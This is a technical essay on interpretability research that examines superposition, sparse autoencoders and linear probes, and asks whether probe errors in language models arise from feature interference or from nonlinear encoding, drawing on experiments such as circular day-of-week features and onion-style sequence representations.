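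The same construction works for a million features. If a* and b* each have their own dimension, bᵢ·aⱼ equals cᵢ·cⱼ for every pair, so two extra dimensions are enough to make all the representation vectors nearly parallel without changing any readout. In the general proof, a* and b* only have to be nearly perpendicular to the other vectors, and the number of dimensions needed is still of order k² log m. A researcher who measured only the representation vectors would find overlaps of 0.99 and expect overwhelming interference, although there would be almost none.

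This arrangement needs long vectors. In the example, each vector has a length of about 10, while the product of a probe vector with its own representation vector is only 1. A long probe vector also amplifies any noise in the activations. Garg and colleagues show what happens if no representation or probe vector is longer than γ and every readout is within ε of the true value. The cosine between a feature's two vectors must then be at least (1 − ε)/γ², and the cosine between the representation vectors of two different features can be at most

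εγ²/(1 − ε) + √(1 − (1 − ε)²/γ⁴).

The same limit applies to two probe vectors. When γ is 1 and ε approaches zero, each probe vector converges to its own representation vector, because two vectors of length at most 1 can have a dot product of 1 only if they are identical. The vectors for different features also become perpendicular.

The limit is weak for realistic errors. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, it allows a cosine of up to 0.55, or an angle as small as 57 degrees. If the vectors can be 20 per cent longer, the maximum cosine rises to 0.94. So accurate linear readout implies nearly right angles only if the readouts are almost perfect and the vectors are almost as short as possible. Training that penalises large weights may produce such an arrangement, but then the nearly right angles are evidence about the vectors' lengths as well as about superposition.

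### The overlap that matters for interference

We should therefore test the product bᵢ·aⱼ from the readout equation, which, unlike the angle between two representation vectors, does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If we stretch the activations and representation vectors along some direction, we have to shrink the probe vectors along it by the same factor to keep their outputs the same, which leaves every product unchanged.

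The results of Park and colleagues fit this description better than talk of perpendicular concepts suggests. The average difference between the vectors for pairs such as "queen" and "king" works as a probe vector, because its product with the activation vector gives the model's preference for the female word. They prove that multiplying a probe vector by the matrix of a causal inner product gives the concept's representation vector, the direction in which moving the activations changes that concept alone. The causal inner product of two concepts is therefore the product of one concept's representation vector with the other's probe vector, assuming that C⁻¹ is the right matrix. They also tested probes on Wikipedia passages and found that the direction for French and Spanish distinguished the two languages but the gender direction did not.

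In an SAE, the encoder weights for an entry act as its probe vector and the decoder weights act as its representation vector. Garg and colleagues say that researchers have been confused about which is the feature's "true" direction, and their construction shows that the two can legitimately differ.

Miller and colleagues measured only the overlaps between decoder directions. They trained SAEs with 65,536 entries on a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B, varying the strength of a penalty on overlap. Overlap was greatest without the penalty, so they conclude that features do not tend towards right angles unless training forces them to. This is evidence against treating near-orthogonality as a law, but it compares unpenalised SAEs with penalised ones, not with chance. Their measure adds up the squared overlaps of about 524,000 pairs, so random unit vectors in d dimensions would score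 about 524,000/d. Only a score well above that would show that the features are closer together than expected by chance. After they fine-tuned the language model around each SAE, its accuracy on mathematics problems did not differ significantly between SAEs. The model could apparently work with either geometry, so the angles in a dictionary may reflect how researchers trained the SAE.

### Measurements that could tell the explanations apart

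Overlaps between unrelated features would be informative if they were larger than chance. If the typical dot product between probes and other features were 0.05 in a layer of 4,096 dimensions, with all of them unit vectors, the features would behave as if they were spread over only 400 dimensions. The standard deviation of the interference would then be about three times what √(k/d) predicts, which could explain errors that random directions cannot. The researcher would first have to check that the features are unrelated, since networks may place features that occur together close to each other.

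A researcher would also have to account for how many pairs she searched. For one pair chosen in advance, an overlap of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero and almost certainly not due to chance. Among all pairs of a million random directions, about 80 pairs would overlap by at least that much.

Overlaps much smaller than expected by chance would count against superposition among the features measured. Suppose that 1,000 features in the same layer had typical overlaps of 0.001 instead of 0.016. Training must then have separated them, and they would barely interfere with one another. A defender of the hypothesis could still attribute interference to unmeasured features, but not to these 1,000.

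The baseline is higher for long vectors, because the typical size of bᵢ·aⱼ for randomly oriented vectors is the product of their lengths divided by √d. If the vectors were as long as those in the four-dimensional example, this would be about 1.6 in 4,096 dimensions, larger than the signal of 1. Products near zero between such vectors would therefore be strong evidence that the network or the probe's training had arranged them to avoid interference.

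The most useful test is still whether the individual dot products between feature and probe directions predict which features a probe confuses. A successful prediction might depend only on the typical size of these overlaps, so the researcher can repeat the test after randomly reassigning the products among features of similar frequency and strength. This keeps the distribution of overlaps the same, so if the real products predict better, the improvement must come from how much each particular feature overlaps with each probe.

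## Estimating the number of features without assuming the answer

A researcher who wants to explain a probe's errors by interference has to estimate the number of active features (k), their strengths and their overlaps with the probe without using those errors. Otherwise the interference explanation can fit any error rate.

Suppose a probe is wrong on 30 per cent of balanced data in a layer of 4,096 dimensions. A defender of the linear representation hypothesis could use the square-root law to attribute the errors to about 3,700 other active features of equal strength. If she also assumed that 1 in 10,000 features is active on a typical text, she could conclude that the layer stores 37 million. Or she could suppose that only 100 other features are active, each six times as strong as the probe's own. She could explain any other error rate by adjusting these assumptions, so no error rate could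 count against her explanation. But if she has separate evidence that about 100 equally strong features are active, the law predicts an error rate of 0.07 per cent, and random overlaps cannot account for the rest of the errors.

Her estimate of k does not have to be precise. If she counted 50 active features but had missed nine out of ten, the true number would be 500 and the predicted error rate about 8 per cent, still far below 30 per cent.

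### What sparse autoencoders count

SAEs provide the most common estimates. The number of dictionary entries that ever become active estimates m, and the average number active on one input estimates k. The entries' activations estimate the features' strengths, and the products between encoder and decoder weights estimate the overlaps.

However, researchers largely choose both counts when they design an SAE. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 4,096 dimensions. These SAEs always keep 50 entries active. With 50 equally strong features, the law predicts about 3 errors in a million, but the 50 is a setting of the SAE, so the prediction is weak evidence about the model.

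Researchers can test SAEs on artificial activations built from directions they chose. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Korznikov and co-authors mixed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and gave the SAEs 3,200 dictionary entries and the correct number of active ones. Two common designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match in their dictionaries (a cosine of at least 0.8). Another design recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions. When some features were much more frequent than others, the designs recovered between 7 and 43 per cent. So even when an SAE reconstructs activations well, the overlaps between its dictionary entries may differ from those between the real features.

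The dictionary can also be far too large. Makelov and co-authors, whose work Shi and colleagues review, generated data from just two clusters in 100 dimensions. A random 1,000-entry dictionary scored better on the SAE's training objective than the best two-entry dictionary. This is called feature splitting, and it inflates m. In the language model GPT-2 small, the same researchers found a single yes-or-no property spread over at least ten entries.

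Absorption makes k too small. Suppose a model stores "begins with S" along a₁ and "is the word 'short'" along a₂, so that the word "short" produces a₁ + a₂. An SAE can use one entry for a₁ + a₂ and leave the "begins with S" entry inactive on this word. The reconstruction is just as good, and the sparsity penalty is lower because one entry is active instead of two. Chanin and co-authors found this case in SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. The "begins with S" entry was inactive on "short", and deleting the entry for "short" greatly weakened the model's ability to name the first letter. Average absorption rates reached about 35 per cent in some SAEs and rose as dictionaries grew. Small dictionaries instead merge correlated features into one entry, which makes m too small.

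SAEs also learn somewhat different dictionaries each time researchers train them. Leask and co-authors trained two SAEs with 3,072 entries from different random starting points, and 94 per cent of the entries in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine of at least 0.7. But when they trained another SAE on the 49,152 directions of a larger dictionary, it explained 55 per cent of their variance by combining about four of its own entries for each direction. Many entries may therefore be combinations of simpler features, and the feature count depends on where one stops dividing them.

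A newer method that splits a network's weights instead of its activations gave a steadier count. When Bushnaq and co-authors (2026) varied the number of available components by a factor of eight in a small language model, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. But these components are pieces of the network's computation, so counting them does not estimate how many features a layer stores.

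The estimated strengths and overlaps also have problems. Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions from one public collection of SAEs were about 10 per cent shorter than the original activations. Korznikov and co-authors froze some SAEs' directions at their random starting values and trained only the rest. On a test of how well a short description predicts when an entry is active, these SAEs and similarly restricted ones scored 0.87, and normal ones scored 0.90. A high score on this test is therefore little reason to trust the overlaps between an SAE's directions. SAEs also tend to fail on new combinations of features, where a defender most needs the estimates.

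### The entropy-based count

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, try to reduce the dependence on dictionary size by giving less weight to entries that contribute little. They add up each entry's activations over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries, which gives entry i a share pᵢ. The number of effective features is then

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

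If 1,000 entries have equal shares, F is 1,000. If one more entry takes half of the total and the 1,000 share the other half equally, F drops to about 63. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons the layer would need to carry the same features without interference, and they say a layer is in superposition if F exceeds its actual number of neurons.

Bereska and colleagues tested the method on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons. The counts from SAEs had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed directly from the toy models' weights. This high correlation means that the method ranks the models well, but every count could still be off by the same factor. In small networks with 64 neurons, the count stopped growing as the dictionary grew, provided the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty it kept growing, which they attribute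 to splitting. The method found no superposition in small transformers that reversed or sorted short sequences. F never rose above the number of neurons, and compressing the models further made them fail.

For one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, 21,000 SAE entries were active at least once. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for this layer, but a figure caption gives about 10,000, which is 20 times the number of neurons. Either number would mean strong superposition, but Bereska and colleagues recommend using their measure for comparisons rather than as a literal count.

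Even an exact value of F would not give the amount of interference, because F does not measure how many features are active together. If a layer stored 5,600 equally common features and only one was ever active at a time, F would be 5,600, but active features would never interfere with each other's readout.

### The circularity objection

A sparse autoencoder can only describe an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, so its dictionary alone cannot show that the network stores features as directions. Bereska and colleagues list the assumption that it does among the limitations of their method.

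The assumption can even make evidence against linear storage look like evidence for the interference explanation. Suppose a network stores the day of the week as a position on a circle. An SAE might use seven entries, one for each day, spaced about 51 degrees apart. A researcher would count seven features in two dimensions, with an overlap of 0.62 between neighbouring days. If a probe for Monday then responded to Tuesday, she would blame superposition, although the overlap comes from how the SAE divided up the circle. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Bhalla and co-authors on Llama 3.1 8B in which SAEs needed many more entries to cover curved shapes than the shapes had dimensions.

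SAEs can still provide some evidence, because an SAE can fail to reconstruct the activations fully, and other kinds of storage might show up in the part it leaves out.

### The part that sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Engels and colleagues studied this part in Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2. They subtracted each SAE's reconstruction from the activations and used linear regression to predict the resulting error from the original activations. The regression explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. They call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

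In the middle layers they examined, larger dictionaries reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant, as long as the number of active entries stayed the same. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted the unexplained share of the variance with the formula

0.186 + 2.708 × (number of entries)^−0.317.

This gives 31 per cent for 16,384 entries, 22 per cent for a million, and never less than 18.6 per cent, if the trend continues. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the dictionary grew.

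The nonlinear error does not seem to consist of rare features that the SAE had not yet learned. If it did, a larger dictionary should have reduced it. Engels and colleagues found further signs of this. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error left 59 per cent of its variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for those trained on the linear error, and their dictionary entries were harder to interpret. A better encoder reduced the total error by 3 to 5 per cent but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

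They also tested whether a linear regression on the activations could predict their squared length. It should if each activation vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features that are each 0 or 1, because the squared length is then roughly a weighted sum of those features. The regression predicted the squared length of the original activations almost perfectly, which they consider reassuring for the linear representation hypothesis, but it did worse on the nonlinear error.

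A critic cannot conclude from this that the nonlinear error contains nonlinearly stored concepts. An SAE's encoder is nonlinear and can introduce such errors, and the activations may also contain a dense component that no sparse dictionary can capture. As Shi and colleagues point out, nobody has derived the 18.6 per cent constant from the theory of interference, so a defender cannot cite it as a measurement of superposition either.

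Under the square-root law, interference depends on the total squared strength of the active features, so the amount of variance an SAE misses limits how much interference the missing features can add. This limit applies even if the missing part hides thousands of active features, as the defender might suggest, which would raise k. If an SAE explains 70 per cent of the variance, the missing 30 per cent can raise the variance of the interference by at most about 43 per cent, unless it is concentrated along the probe. In the example with 100 active features, that increase would raise the error rate from 0.07 per cent to about 0.4 per cent.

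Later work measured how much the missing part matters for explaining behaviour. In a 2025 study by Ameisen and co-authors, summarised by Shi and colleagues, 39 per cent of the influence between input and output still passed through unexplained error terms when a dictionary spanned several layers, compared with 63 per cent when each layer had its own dictionary. These percentages measure paths of influence, so they are not directly comparable with shares of variance. Even a small unexplained share of variance can contain something important. In 2026, Gurnee and co-authors found that a component with only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance of a concept's vector could affect a model's answers much more than the rest.

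### Estimates without a dictionary

Under the assumptions of the square-root law, a researcher can estimate the effective number of active features without an SAE. The squared length of a sum of nearly perpendicular vectors is roughly the sum of their squared lengths, so the average squared distance of the activation vectors from their mean is roughly the total squared strength of the active features. The researcher then subtracts the average activation vector for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it to get the concept's own contribution, and divides the total by the squared length of that contribution. If the total is 400 and the squared length is 4, the effective number is 100.

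This estimate does not use the probe's errors. It counts everything in the activations, whether or not the network stores it linearly, so it can show that random interference is too small to explain the errors, but it cannot show that interference caused them. The estimate is too high if a few very strong directions account for most of the total, because a trained probe can avoid those directions.

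Researchers can also avoid assuming the answer by studying networks whose features they already know. Karvonen and co-authors trained SAEs on a model that had learned chess from lists of moves, where the rules determine what is on every square. According to Shi and colleagues, linear probes scored 0.98 at identifying properties of the board, while the best SAE entries scored 0.48. SAEs for an untrained model scored 0.11, so the SAEs for the trained model detected something it had learned, but they missed much of what was linearly accessible. A researcher who counted only their entries would have underestimated how many features the model stored.

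In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) compressed the same artificial features into two separate layers and compared the layers' activations. They derived that, for independent random directions, standard measures of similarity fall to about d/m when m is much larger than d, even though both layers store the same features. Simulations agreed with the formula. SAEs partly restored the similarity, both for the artificial features and in pretrained vision and language models. This is expected under superposition, but for the pretrained models the argument again relies on SAEs. One cannot simply solve the formula for m either, because networks trained on similar data may have related directions.

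### Changing the amount of superposition

If superposition causes an effect, changing the amount of superposition should change the effect. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) varied the amount of superposition in toy models, without changing the data, by adjusting weight decay, a training rule that shrinks a network's weights. With strong weight decay, the models represented roughly as many features as they had dimensions and did not represent the rest. When they reversed the rule so that it pushed each feature's vector towards length 1, the models represented nearly all 1,000 features in 10 to 100 dimensions.

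Loss fell with width d in different ways for the two kinds of model. Models with little superposition made errors mainly on the features they ignored, so their loss depended on how common those features were. If the frequency of the feature with rank i is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/d^(α−1). Models with strong superposition made errors because their feature vectors overlapped. The squared overlaps shrink as 1/d, and the loss also fell as 1/d for a wide range of frequency distributions. It fell faster only when α was above about 1.5.

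Liu and colleagues then compared these predictions with four families of open language models. They treated the words and word pieces in a model's vocabulary as features, so they could read m and the feature directions from the model without an SAE. The frequencies of these features had an α close to 1. With little superposition, the loss should therefore hardly improve with width, whereas with strong superposition it should fall with an exponent of 1. They measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, and calculated 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results on another family, Chinchilla.

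This is good evidence against the version with little superposition, because the two predictions were far apart. It is weaker evidence that the improvement comes from reduced interference. Wider language models are usually deeper as well, and Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss due to limited depth shrinks at a similar rate. They also mention another theory that predicts a loss proportional to 1/d, though they think it applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need. Vocabulary size is also only a lower bound on the number of concepts a model represents, and it does not show how many are active in a middle layer, where researchers usually place their probes.

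Adversarial training, which exposes a network to inputs with small changes designed to cause errors, might be another way to change superposition. Elhage and colleagues suggested that interference makes networks vulnerable to such changes, and Gorton and Lewis reported in 2025 that adversarial training reduces superposition in toy models. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested a possible reason in toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Thirty features were strong and 70 were weak, with values 30 times smaller, so small changes to the input could easily obscure the weak ones. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels.

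Elimadi knew in advance which features the models should drop, so the result does not depend on an SAE. But the experiment covered only sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90, chosen because adversarial training consistently removed more features there. The features also differed so much in strength that the weak ones were easy to drop.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features in small image classifiers that distinguished two classes, but reduced it by up to 60 per cent in those that distinguished ten. Networks with more capacity tended to gain features. Bereska's team measured the number of features with SAEs, so the measurement could explain some of the disagreement with the toy models. Either way, a researcher cannot assume that adversarial training has reduced superposition in her network.

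Weight decay seems more promising for testing the interference explanation. A researcher could train two networks on the same data with different amounts of weight decay and fit probes for features that both networks store. If interference causes the probes' errors, the probes should err less often in the network that stores fewer features. The researcher would have to check that weight decay has not also weakened the probed features.

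### Telling interference from real connections

Interference affects the connections between features as well as their readouts. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, examines this in a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and has to return each feature unchanged. The effective weight from feature j to feature i is aᵢ·aⱼ. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, so the weights between different features are interference.

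They trained the network twice from different random starting points and compared the weights. The real connections were positive in both networks, while the interference weights were unrelated between the two. They had seen the same pattern in an earlier study of a one-layer language model, which suggests that the language model has interference weights too.

In this network the real weights are also larger than the interference weights, so a threshold could separate them. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder case, a network that represented 128 features in 16 dimensions and had to combine features instead of just copying them. In that network the real and interference weights overlapped in size, as they had for one feature of the language model.

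They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They then tried to predict which weights were real from measures that are easier to compute, such as a weight's size, its average effect and how often it has an effect. None of these measures identified all the real weights without also including interference. The measures were better at finding the weights that mattered most for the loss, a result the researchers call "much more promising", but the note gives only curves and no overall accuracy.

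Testing every weight is impractical in a large model, because 10 million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues suggest testing a small sample of weights to check the measures that need less computation. They ask readers to treat all their results with low confidence, like preliminary experiments a colleague presents at a lab meeting.

A researcher could study probes without knowing m or k by comparing two training runs. If random overlaps cause a probe's errors, probes for the same concept in two separately trained networks should make mistakes on largely different texts. Wrong labels would cause mistakes on the same texts in both. Shared mistakes might also come from a nonlinear encoding that both networks learned, or from overlaps between related concepts such as "Christmas" and "December", since both networks would learn these overlaps from the same data.

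## Interference or nonlinear encoding as the cause of probe error

Researchers usually test for nonlinear encoding by training a small neural network to read the concept from the activations and checking whether it does better than a linear probe. This comparison cannot distinguish nonlinear encoding from interference, because a nonlinear probe can also do better when the concept is encoded linearly.

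### Why a better nonlinear probe does not settle the question

In the code with two features in one dimension, a ReLU recovered a rare feature almost perfectly, while the best linear readout explained half of its variance. Shi and colleagues use the term non-linear superposition for cases like this, where only a nonlinear decoder can recover the feature to the required tolerance. A linear probe with a threshold still classified nearly every input correctly in the two-feature code, but in other linear codes even classification requires a nonlinear decoder.

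In the pentagon example, five features are represented in two dimensions by equally long vectors, with neighbouring vectors 72 degrees apart. Suppose that each feature has the value 1 when active and that at most two are active at once. Features 1 and 3 together then produce a vector in the same direction as feature 2 alone, but only 0.62 times as long. All 16 possible combinations produce different vectors, so a nonlinear probe can identify every one.

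No linear classifier can detect feature 1 in all of these combinations. The vectors for "1 and 3" and "1 and 4" average to (0.19, 0). This point lies between (0, 0), where no feature is active, and (0.62, 0), where features 2 and 5 are active. A linear classifier that correctly classifies feature 1 as absent at both endpoints also classifies it as absent at every point between them, so it must miss feature 1 in at least one of the two combinations.

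A language model might easily read such a code. Vompa points out that transformers can carry out iterative sparse decoding, so they could use features that neither linear probes nor standard SAEs can read.

If the nonlinear probe does no better than the linear one, the result is also hard to interpret. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to memorise and repeat sequences of symbols. In networks with 64 units, a linear probe recovered 1 per cent of the sequences and a nonlinear probe (a small neural network) recovered 4 per cent. The trained networks themselves repeated 97 per cent correctly, so they held information that the nonlinear probe could not extract.

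### Probes on new combinations of features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested linear probes on artificial data in which features were stored linearly by construction. Each active feature had a value between 0 and 1, and a random matrix compressed all the features into fewer dimensions. The task was to tell whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5.

The training data left out certain combinations of features. Whenever feature 1 was active in training, the other active features came from the first half of the list. When it was inactive, they could come from anywhere in the list. In the test data, feature 1 was always active, but the other active features came from the second half. A probe that had partly relied on the features active alongside feature 1 in training would therefore fail.

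The experiment compared four ways of reading the activations:

- a linear probe on the activations themselves
- several types of SAE
- sparse coding with the true feature directions, which searches separately for each input for a small set of features that reproduces it
- sparse coding with directions learned from the activations.

For the comparison of accuracy, the researchers trained the same kind of linear classifier on the output of each method.

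With 100 features in 47 dimensions and 10 features active, the linear probe was right on 68 per cent of the new combinations. Sparse coding with learned directions was right on 88 per cent, and all the SAEs did worse than the linear probe. With the true directions, sparse coding was right on about 97 per cent for every number of features tested, from 50 to 10,000. The activations therefore contained nearly all the information that the linear probe did not recover.

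Random interference accounts for only part of the linear probe's errors. The nine other active features have an average squared value of one third, so by the square-root law the interference has a standard deviation of √(3/47), or about 0.25. A probe that read along feature 1's direction would be right about 80 per cent of the time. The fitted probe scored 12 percentage points lower, presumably because it had learned to use the features that were active alongside feature 1 in training.

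The linear probes did even worse at estimating the features' values. With 10,000 features, their outputs correlated with the true values at only 0.07 on average. Yet when feature 1 was above 0.5 in one sample and below 0.5 in another, the output for that feature was higher for the first sample about 93 per cent of the time. A low correlation is therefore poor evidence that a linear probe cannot classify.

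The SAEs failed mainly because they had learned the wrong directions, so replacing their encoders with sparse coding hardly helped. When 10 of 5,000 features were active, one common type of SAE activated about 120 features, of which fewer than 1 per cent were correct. Another type activated the right number, but only 3 per cent of them were correct.

Sparse coding also had more difficulty learning the directions as the number of features grew. With 10,000 features, its estimates had an average correlation of about 0.3 with the true values, and it classified less accurately than the linear probe. If sparse coding does not improve on a linear probe in a language model, interference could still be causing the probe's errors, because sparse coding might have learned the wrong directions.

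### The same comparison in language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then compared three of the methods on activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. The eight tasks included identifying a person's occupation from a biography, the topic of a news article and the language of a text. Nobody knows the true directions in these models, so the researchers had to leave out the method that uses them. Average accuracies, in per cent, were:

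| Model | Linear probe | SAE | Sparse coding, learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21 | 92.21 | 92.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.62 | 94.63 | 95.79 |

In Gemma, sparse coding beat the linear probe on six of the eight tasks and the SAE on all eight. But its average advantage over the linear probe was only 0.17 points in each model. In Pythia, the linear probe's score varied by about that much between runs. In Gemma, sparse coding removed about 4 per cent of the linear probe's errors, leaving the rest unexplained.

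Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that one would expect this ranking from their controlled experiments. That holds for the experiments with up to about 500 features, where sparse coding beat the linear probe, but in the larger simulations sparse coding did worse than the probe. The dictionaries for the language models had 2,048 and 16,384 entries, and the models may store many more features than that.

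The small gain can also be explained without interference. A classifier that uses thousands of sparse features is a nonlinear function of the original activations, so it may fit a complicated category better regardless of how the model stores that category. An occupation, for example, is probably not a single feature.

The researchers also acknowledge that these tests did not hold out any combinations of concepts, because no public natural-language benchmark does so. Their simulations show that interference can make a linear probe fail on new combinations even when the storage is linear. The language-model results show that sparse coding is practical at this scale, but not whether interference causes the errors of linear probes there.

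### Running the noise law backwards

A defender who attributes a probe's errors to random interference can calculate how many active features her explanation needs. Suppose that a probe in a layer of 4,096 dimensions is right on 80 per cent of balanced data. In a normal distribution, 20 per cent of values lie more than 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. The distance of ½ to the threshold must therefore equal 0.84 standard deviations, which gives a standard deviation of 0.59. Since the variance of the interference is k/d,

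k = 0.59² × 4,096 ≈ 1,450 (without rounding the 0.59).

Interference can therefore explain the probe's error only if about 1,450 other features are active, each as strong as the feature the probe detects. The number would be about 190 if the probe were 99 per cent accurate, and about 620 if it were 90 per cent accurate.

The figure of 1,450 active features supports the interference explanation only if separate evidence matches it, such as the estimate of the effective number of active features made without a dictionary. If that estimate is close to 1,450, random interference is large enough to explain the errors. If it is 200, the law predicts an accuracy of almost 99 per cent, so most of the errors must have another cause.

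Other probes in the same layer provide a second check, because the other features active on a text are nearly the same whichever concept a researcher reads from it. If a probe for an equally strong concept reaches 99 per cent accuracy on similar texts, there cannot be 1,450 equally strong active features with random overlaps. The defender would then have to show that the inaccurate probe overlaps unusually heavily with other features.

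The required number is higher than 1,450 if the probe has learned to avoid some common features, and lower if features are correlated. For example, it is about 360 if features are active in groups of four that overlap equally with the probe.

Unequal strengths weaken the check more. With only 100 other active features, the law still gives 80 per cent accuracy if each is 3.8 times as strong as the probed feature, because 100 × 3.8² is about 1,450. The defender can therefore explain the error by claiming that the concept is weak, instead of claiming that an implausibly large number of features are active. Researchers can test this claim by measuring the concept's strength from the difference in average activations between texts with and without it, though this will overestimate the strength if related concepts are also more common in the texts with the concept.

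If a few features are very strong, the effective number no longer determines the error rate. A single feature 38 times as strong as the probe's own also counts as about 1,450 features. With a typical overlap of 1/64, it raises the readout by about 0.6 whenever it is active. The readout is 0 or 0.6 without the concept and 1 or 1.6 with it, so a threshold of 0.8 separates the two groups perfectly. A defender who cites an effective number of 1,450 therefore also has to show that many features contribute to it.

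### Where the two explanations differ

A backwards calculation can show that random interference is too small to explain the probe's error, but finding that it is large enough does not rule out nonlinear encoding. To rule that out, researchers need observations that would differ depending on which explanation is correct.

| Observation | If interference causes the errors | If nonlinear encoding causes them | What can hide the difference |
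|---|---|---|---|
| More unrelated features become active | Errors increase, and each feature shifts the readout by a predictable amount | Errors depend mainly on the value of the concept itself | Related features can improve the readout |
| Sparse decoding with an independently learned dictionary | Large gain over the linear probe, including on new combinations | Little gain, or many entries for one concept | Poor directions in the dictionary |
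| Two features occur together | Their effects on the activations add up | The effect of one can depend on the other | Normalisation, or a separate feature for the combination |
| The concept changes while other features stay fixed | The activations move along a straight line | They can follow a curve | Several yes-or-no features can also lie on a circle |
| A wider layer with the same active features | Errors decrease | Errors remain if the encoding stays the same | The wider network may encode the concept differently |

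The added features have to be unrelated to the concept because related ones can help the readout, as Prieto and colleagues found. The dictionary has to be trained on other texts, without the probe's labels. Otherwise, sparse decoding might improve only because it has adapted to the same task.

To test whether effects add up, a researcher can compare four versions of a text, such as a question and a statement in both French and English. With linear storage of the two features, the difference between the French and English activations should be the same for questions as for statements:

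y(French question) − y(English question) = y(French statement) − y(English statement).

If the two sides differ clearly, the two features alone cannot explain the activations. But equality does not prove that each feature varies along a line. For example, a network could represent the day of the week as a point on a circle and add the same point to its activations whether the text is in French or English.

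### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found such circles in language models. They grouped SAE dictionary entries with similar directions and examined the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 small, the activations for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century formed circles in calendar order. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger model.

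To check that a circle was more than two ordinary features side by side, they defined two ways a two-dimensional feature can be split. Its coordinates may vary independently after a suitable rotation, as latitude and longitude might, or it may consist of parts that are never active together, as with a separate direction for each breed of dog. They scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 on how far each group was from both cases, and the three calendar groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

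They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it correctly answered only 8 and 10, about as many as it would by guessing.

In the two more successful models, Engels and colleagues moved the activations to the point on the circle for a different day or month and set everything else in the layer to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer, which is good evidence that the models use the circles in these tasks. Interference from the original text cannot account for the effect, because the other features were set to their averages.

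A circular arrangement of the days of the week is compatible with linear storage if each day is a separate yes-or-no feature. Seven fixed vectors pointing at seven places on a circle produce the same activations as a circular encoding of the day. If the feature is the day as a number from 1 to 7, no single direction can represent it. Two linear readouts can still recover the position on the circle, which is how Engels and colleagues found it.

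Two further experiments bear on whether the circle is more than seven fixed vectors. In one, the researchers moved Mistral's activations to points inside and outside the circle, and the model's answer depended on the angle. A model that took the dot product of the activation with each of seven day vectors and chose the day with the largest product would behave the same way, because moving straight outwards multiplies all seven products by the same factor.

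The other experiment used texts such as "very early on Monday", whose activations lay closer to Sunday than those for plain "Monday". A continuous circular encoding would produce this, but so would a mixture of the Sunday and Monday vectors. An equal mixture of the two vectors would lie inside the circle, at 90 per cent of its radius. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to measure the activations' distance from the centre and allow for changes in the overall strength of the representation.

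A circular arrangement also makes a probe more sensitive to interference from other concepts. If the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, the readout along Monday's vector is 1 for Monday and 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday. The best threshold is about 0.81, which is only 0.19 from either value, compared with 0.5 for a feature with no others close to it. With 100 other active features in 4,096 dimensions, the probe would miss about 11 per cent of Mondays and respond to about 11 per cent of Sundays and Tuesdays, whereas the error rate for the isolated feature would be 0.07 per cent. The probe therefore confuses Monday with Sunday and Tuesday because of the arrangement, but interference determines the texts in which it does so.

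An earlier version of the paper led to a debate about whether a circle counts as nonlinear. Engels and colleagues now agree that their features are linear in the sense that each lies in a flat space of few dimensions. They call them nonlinear only because that space has more than one dimension. According to Csordás and colleagues, Chris Olah argued that the use of directions matters more to the linear representation hypothesis than one-dimensionality does.

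### Positions stored by size

Csordás and colleagues wanted a counterexample to the claim that networks represent features as directions. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a single activation vector. Each network read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30, then repeated them from memory. The networks had 48 to 1,024 units, and all repeated at least 95 per cent of the test sequences without a mistake.

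The first hypothesis was that each position in the sequence had its own set of dimensions. The test was to copy those dimensions from one sequence to another and check whether the network then repeated the new symbols. The edits worked every time in networks with 1,024 units and 91 per cent of the time with 512, but practically never with 64. Editing dimensions for pairs of neighbouring symbols worked with 256 units but also failed with 64.

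The smallest networks instead stored a given symbol along the same direction whatever its position in the sequence, but with a smaller magnitude at later positions. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. To repeat the sequence, the network identifies the symbol with the largest magnitude, subtracts it and continues with the next largest. A probe built to do the same recovered 97 per cent of sequences in networks with 64 units.

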